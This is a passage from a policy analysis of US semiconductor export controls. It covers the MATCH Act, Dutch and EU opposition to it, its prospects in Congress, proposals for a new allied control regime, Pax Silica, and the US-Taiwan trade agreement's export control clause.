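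The fear of Chinese retaliation has much stronger evidence, including the 2023 mineral restrictions and the Nexperia dispute. Under its April 2026 regulations, Beijing could also punish ASML for obeying an American order. Under the Senate bill, officials would assess "positive incentives" for allies, but the bill provides no money to compensate them for lost sales or minerals.

Direct American controls might shift some of the blame, since the Dutch government could tell Beijing that it had opposed them. China would still find it easier to punish the Netherlands than the United States.

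The bill could also worsen shortages of memory chips. CXMT, which has about a tenth of the DRAM market, might be unable to maintain its output without foreign parts and engineers. The exception for existing foreign-owned plants limits the risk, because Samsung and SK Hynix could keep making memory in China. Any loss would also be gradual, as machines failed. But losing even a few per cent of supply could raise prices noticeably in a tight market, and a new memory plant takes years to build.

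The bill would also cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign components, in response to ASML's warning about faster Chinese substitution. The parts suggested in the House rewrite include lasers, optics, power generators and electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place. Losing them could slow the toolmakers considerably if they still depend on such imports. It could also create a protected market for Chinese component makers, as earlier controls did for makers of whole machines. Which effect would be larger probably depends on the part, since optics are much harder to replace than a power supply.

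### The Dutch campaign

Dutch ministers had been lobbying against the MATCH Act for months before it reached the defence bill. In June, NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reported their second visit to Washington in a short time. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 18 November the government had begun to oppose the act openly, telling Politico that its reach was unacceptable between partners.

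The Dutch then took their case to Brussels and won the backing of Germany, France and three other EU members at the end of November. Germany has its own stake because its companies supply ASML with optics and lasers, and the bill covers components as well as machines. Trade commissioner Šefčovič demanded that allied controls be "agreed, not imposed" but also offered closer coordination, which suggests that the EU objects mainly to the method and may accept some of the bill's restrictions.

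In early December the campaign turned to Congress. The parliamentary letter came first, and The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) describes it as unusually coordinated. Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). Sjoerdsma planned to fly from a trade mission in the United Arab Emirates to Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December.

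Japan's government appears to have said much less in public, although Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron are all exposed. It may prefer private talks or be content to let the Dutch lead, so its silence does not necessarily mean that it consents.

The Dutch reaction somewhat supports CSIS's view that public American demands make controls harder for allied governments to defend at home. A minister who has promised parliament to do everything possible to stop the bill cannot easily adopt the same controls five months later. But the Dutch have an obvious reason to sound firm while Congress is still deciding, and their position could soften once the alternative is American control of ASML's licences.

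### Will it pass in 2026?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a version of the MATCH Act with bipartisan support, and by July the Senate's managers planned to include the act in their defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it, along with two bills on AI chips.

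A delay to the MATCH Act still looked possible on the morning of 8 December. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had told Politico the bill was too broad and might be delayed to 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. The negotiated defence bill released that evening included the MATCH Act, which made a delay much less likely.

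On 9 December the defence bill was due before the House Rules Committee, with final votes in both chambers to follow. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the export controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but Techkoll mentions fears that leaders might tie this one to a temporary budget and get caught in a dispute over government funding. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce the MATCH Act again if it had not passed by then.

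## Proposals for a new regime

The MATCH Act would make allies match American controls without giving them a vote on what those controls cover. Since 2022, several writers have proposed a standing group that excludes Russia and whose members would choose their controls together. No such group exists yet, but the United States has set up a looser partnership called Pax Silica and negotiated a trade agreement with Taiwan that includes export control obligations.

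### Three designs

Wolf and Weinstein (2022) proposed a fifth regime in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It would sit beside the existing four and admit democracies that make advanced technology, or "techno-democracies". A control could qualify by serving an aim of an existing regime that Russia was obstructing. It could also qualify by addressing a problem outside the regimes' mandates, such as China's use of commercial technology to strengthen its military, or the use of such technology to abuse human rights.

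The group would first put in writing the controls on Russia that its members had already adopted, then agree on a charter and test it with one new control, on unlisted goods going to military users in countries under an arms embargo. To join, a government would need the legal power to restrict unlisted goods, named buyers and particular countries. In return, members would remove many export control obstacles to trade among themselves, and most American extraterritorial rules would stop applying to exports from their territory.

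Just Security proposes a smaller "CoCom 2.0" of six governments, which would start with chipmaking equipment and later cover the rest of the chip supply chain. It would build on the STRIDE Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced alongside the MATCH Act in April 2026. The STRIDE Act would direct the State Department to agree with allies on shared objectives, covering chemicals and other materials as well as machines. The MATCH Act would supply the threat, as the Battle Act of 1951 did for CoCom, when the United States threatened to end all aid to any country that let controlled technology go to the Soviet bloc.

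Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with international safeguards. Under the agreement, a new international AI agency would set safety and security standards for developing the most powerful AI models. Members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met the standards.

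| | Wolf and Weinstein | Just Security | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | A core group of techno-democracies | US, Japan, Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan | At least the main chip-producing countries: US, Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea |
| Items | Any goods, software, technology, buyers or uses that members select | Chipmaking equipment, then the whole chip supply chain | The most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
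| Stated purpose | Shared security and human rights aims that existing regimes cannot serve | Limiting China's access to key technologies and making allied supply chains more resilient | Keeping powerful AI from being developed unsafely or insecurely |
| Decision rule | Members identify controls together | None proposed | Access depends on compliance with the agency's standards |
| Shared licensing policy | Members commit to harmonise | The same standards for all members' companies | No large sales to countries that do not comply |
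| Information exchange | Enforcement intelligence and declassified material | No specific system | A registry of chip transfers and summary data on data centres |
| Enforcement | National agencies, working together | Equivalent national enforcement, with the MATCH Act as a threat | Audits, tracking, security features on chips |

### What each would fix

All three designs would get around Russia's veto, but a large group could still be slow. Suppose every member must agree, and each has a 95% chance of accepting a typical proposal, independently of the others. A group of 42, the size of Wassenaar, would adopt about 12% of proposals. The 38 countries Weinstein wanted to build on would adopt about 14%, and a group of six about 74%. Real governments persuade one another, so large groups would do better than this, but they would still have more potential objectors than small ones.

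The six-member group includes the Netherlands and Germany, which both oppose the MATCH Act, and either could block a proposal if decisions had to be unanimous. Under majority voting, the others could overrule the Netherlands on controls for machines that only a Dutch company makes, so the Dutch government would have little reason to join.

The regime Wolf and Weinstein proposed in 2022 comes closest to addressing a gap left by parallel national lists, where two governments control the same machine but only one refuses to license its export. Members would have to commit to harmonising their licensing. Their 2023 paper, *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed*, offered allies ten standards to adopt in the meantime. Under these standards, officials would only have to coordinate licensing "to the extent possible", which is much weaker than CoCom's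 veto. CSIS suggested in 2023 that members of a new coalition should notify one another before exporting. This would at least give governments time to object, which Wassenaar's rules do not.

Belfield's agreement covers the goods that are easiest to track. The most advanced AI chips are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, and he thinks a useful registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors could check random entries, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any missing chip. Inspectors could also help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply, which would arrive late if the chip had been moved from Europe to China.

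However, the agreement depends on an agency that does not exist. Belfield also assumes that AI progress will continue to require ever more computing power, and he accepts that his case would weaken if developers found better algorithms or could train models across many scattered sites. The agreement also would not preserve an American lead, because China could buy the chips if it met the standards.

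### Would members agree to target China?

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement promised not to direct it against any state. Wolf (2023), in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, told a Senate committee that allied officials prefer to keep it that way and are generally averse to "naming and shaming" particular countries or buyers.

A regime's controls could apply to China without naming it. Wolf and Weinstein's trial control would apply to countries under an arms embargo, and Belfield's agreement would apply to any country that failed the agency's standards. Japan's rules on chipmaking equipment already work similarly.

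Neutral wording would not settle the purpose of the controls, though, which officials need to know whenever they decide on a licence. Suppose a Chinese factory that makes chips for cars orders a Japanese etching machine on the group's list. If the purpose is to keep technology from foreign armies, Japanese officials would probably approve the sale, since nothing connects the factory to the military. But if the purpose is to keep China behind in chipmaking, they would refuse, because the factory could later use the machine for advanced chips. Members that had agreed on the list but not on the purpose would treat the same order differently, and the more lenient country's company would get the sale.

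Wolf and Weinstein's proposed regime could respond to China's pursuit of economic dominance where it has become, or could become, a national security threat, but could not be used for trade protection alone. They admit that the two would be difficult to tell apart. The phrase "could become" is so broad that it might cover almost any advanced industry. Just Security goes further, proposing limits on China's production of ordinary chips too, because dependence on them would expose other countries to Chinese pressure.

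Under European law, the Dutch government could justify its controls on advanced lithography machines on public security grounds, but it would have more trouble justifying a ban on tools for making ordinary chips. Members are therefore more likely to accept a country-neutral text and a short list of advanced equipment than an open commitment to strategic advantage. The US decision to license H200 sales to China makes that commitment even harder to request.

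### European doubts

European critics mostly want better coordination without a break from the existing system. Salazar (2024), writing for the Elcano Royal Institute in Madrid, argues that the current regimes should remain the basis for trade in sensitive technology, partly because they let suppliers discuss technical questions with strategic competitors. He wants like-minded suppliers to coordinate more closely, and diplomats to persuade non-members that export controls are legitimate. His approach is compatible with Wolf and Weinstein's proposal, which keeps Wassenaar, but less compatible with a club whose declared aim is to hold China back.

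Allies' limited legal powers are another obstacle. In 2022, Wolf and Weinstein wrote that the Russia controls had proved that allies could change their export control laws. Wolf was less optimistic by February 2023, when he told senators that most allies had to "shoehorn" those controls into sanctions law. Allies can add machines to their lists more easily than they can restrict named buyers, so a full regime would need new legislation in many countries. A group that only shared a list could start sooner.

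### Is a new body feasible?

Wolf reported nine objections that he and Weinstein had heard, most of them about feasibility. Objectors said that officials had no time to negotiate, that no government had a clear vision, and that members would gain only more restrictions on their own companies. Wolf and Weinstein replied that legislatures should pay for more specialists, that allies should set out a vision together, and that a fairly small group of countries makes almost all the technology in question.

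The proposal to reward members with exemptions from American extraterritorial rules has become less persuasive, because BIS later exempted the main toolmaking allies from its chip equipment rules without asking them to join anything. Washington would now have to threaten to withdraw those exemptions, as the MATCH Act would, or offer something else.

Other sceptics thought that agreement among allies fades and that temporary deals on single technologies work better. Wolf and Weinstein also feared that agreement would fade, but they concluded that governments should write cooperation into their laws, budgets and schedules while they still agreed. Events support their fear more than their proposed solution. In 2025 the United States pulled back from joint enforcement against Russia and also from Wassenaar, even though Wassenaar is a standing body. Such institutions can keep specialists in contact,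 but they cannot make a government take part.

Two earlier initiatives also give reason for doubt, since neither became a regime with a shared control list. In 2018, the State Department gathered 15 like-minded countries to build a "coalition of caution" on technology sales to China. In December 2021, the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced a joint initiative on export controls and human rights, but in August 2022 Weinstein noted that it had not come up publicly since.

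The website China-US Focus doubts that a group modelled on CoCom is feasible, noting that CoCom formed in response to the Soviet blockade of Berlin. The SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026) identifies three conditions that made CoCom work: a shared view of the main threat, American economic power and American control of key technology. In 1960 the United States produced nearly 40% of the world's output, so allies had good reason to put its wishes ahead of trade with the Soviet Union. None of these conditions holds as strongly now. Allies disagree about China and trade heavily with it, and the tightest chokepoint is in the Netherlands. A successor would therefore have to give allies more influence than CoCom did.

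Fear of Chinese retaliation is probably the most serious practical objection. Wolf and Weinstein accept that the fear is legitimate but think a coalition could reduce the harm, as other countries' support did for Lithuania in its dispute with China over Taiwan. Lithuania is a weak precedent, because it sold little to China. European carmakers ran short of chips during the Nexperia dispute, even though the Netherlands is in the EU and has powerful allies. A new regime would be more attractive if members promised to share scarce minerals or compensate one another's companies.

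### Is such a club discriminatory?

In 2023, Wolf heard a warning that Beijing would describe a new regime as an elite group hoarding technology at poorer countries' expense, an argument he called false. Chinese state media have since used similar language about Pax Silica. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in Science and Technology Daily, accused Pax Silica's members of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain.

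A restricted group discriminates, since its purpose is to keep some buyers out, but the proposals differ on whether an excluded country can later get in. Under Belfield's agreement, it could do so by meeting published standards. He argues that this would give China a way to regain access to advanced chips, which broad export controls do not. He concedes that critics would still see an unfair divide, as they do with the nuclear treaty, and that large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. Weinstein wanted her regime, once running, to add more countries that matter to high-tech supply chains. The group proposed in Just Security offers neither route.

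American diplomacy has made the accusation easier to believe. In August 2026, a draft American letter warned 35 countries that, having signed Pax Silica or a related AI statement, they could not also join China's rival AI framework, according to *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the closest governments have come to creating a new club. On 12 December 2025, representatives of the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom signed its founding declaration, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed later. NE Global reported in *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* that Taiwan, the EU and Canada attended the launch only as guests.

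India had joined Pax Silica by March 2026. In June, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece announced that they would take part, and Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, put the total at 24 countries. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's Global Times, reported that the EU had also joined. France described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

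The declaration commits its signatories to very little. They agree to cooperate on the computing power, silicon, minerals and energy behind AI, but the European Commission confirmed that the text is a political statement without legal force. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies. Some commentators described the group as a club that could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, but the State Department has consistently presented it as more about AI than semiconductors, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

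Ten members went somewhat further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the signatories proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. The declaration mentions economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers but does not name China. It imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

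Pax Silica's members have no common control list or shared licensing policy, so the tracker Digital Policy Alert overstates what they have agreed by filing it under export licensing requirements. The technology security group could eventually draft both. But of the six governments in the regime proposed in Just Security, only the United States, Japan and South Korea signed in San Francisco, not the Netherlands, Germany or Taiwan.

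Membership does not protect a country from American controls either. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and four days later a new American rule required licences for advanced chips going there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the American export control system.

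Pax Silica may help export controls more through its other projects. The State Department plans to put $250 million into minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. If that made allies less dependent on Chinese minerals, they would have less to fear from Chinese retaliation. The department also wants to test a system in Panama that would compare shipping records to flag risky cargo, which could help customs officers find smuggled chips. It proposed up to $50 million for this test. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received an award, or how much of the larger fund Congress had approved.

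### Export control clauses in trade agreements

The United States has obtained a more specific promise from Taiwan. Article 5.2 of their Agreement on Reciprocal Trade obliges Taiwan to write the foreign direct product rule into its own export control regulations, according to Just Security. In exchange, Taiwan gets better trading terms and access to the American market. Just Security recommends that Washington offer other allies similar deals.

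The clause could matter a great deal because TSMC dominates chip manufacturing. Taiwanese officials could use their own law to police the same foreign-made goods as BIS, which other allies cannot do.

Just Security calls the agreement a "treaty-level" commitment, but its article does not establish whether the agreement has taken effect or whether Taiwan has changed its regulations. Until Taiwan changes them, its officials may have no domestic power to enforce the rule. A binding clause would depart from the informal coordination that Casey described.

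Even then, the clause would not amount to a regime. It joins only two governments, and one of them writes the rules. BIS changes its regulations often, so Taiwan would have to either keep copying decisions it had no vote on or let its controls diverge from American ones. Taiwan's reward also depends on American trade policy, so it would have less reason to comply if Washington raised tariffs again. A series of such agreements could still align several countries' controls with American ones, but those countries would have no forum for settling disagreements with one another or proposing their own controls.
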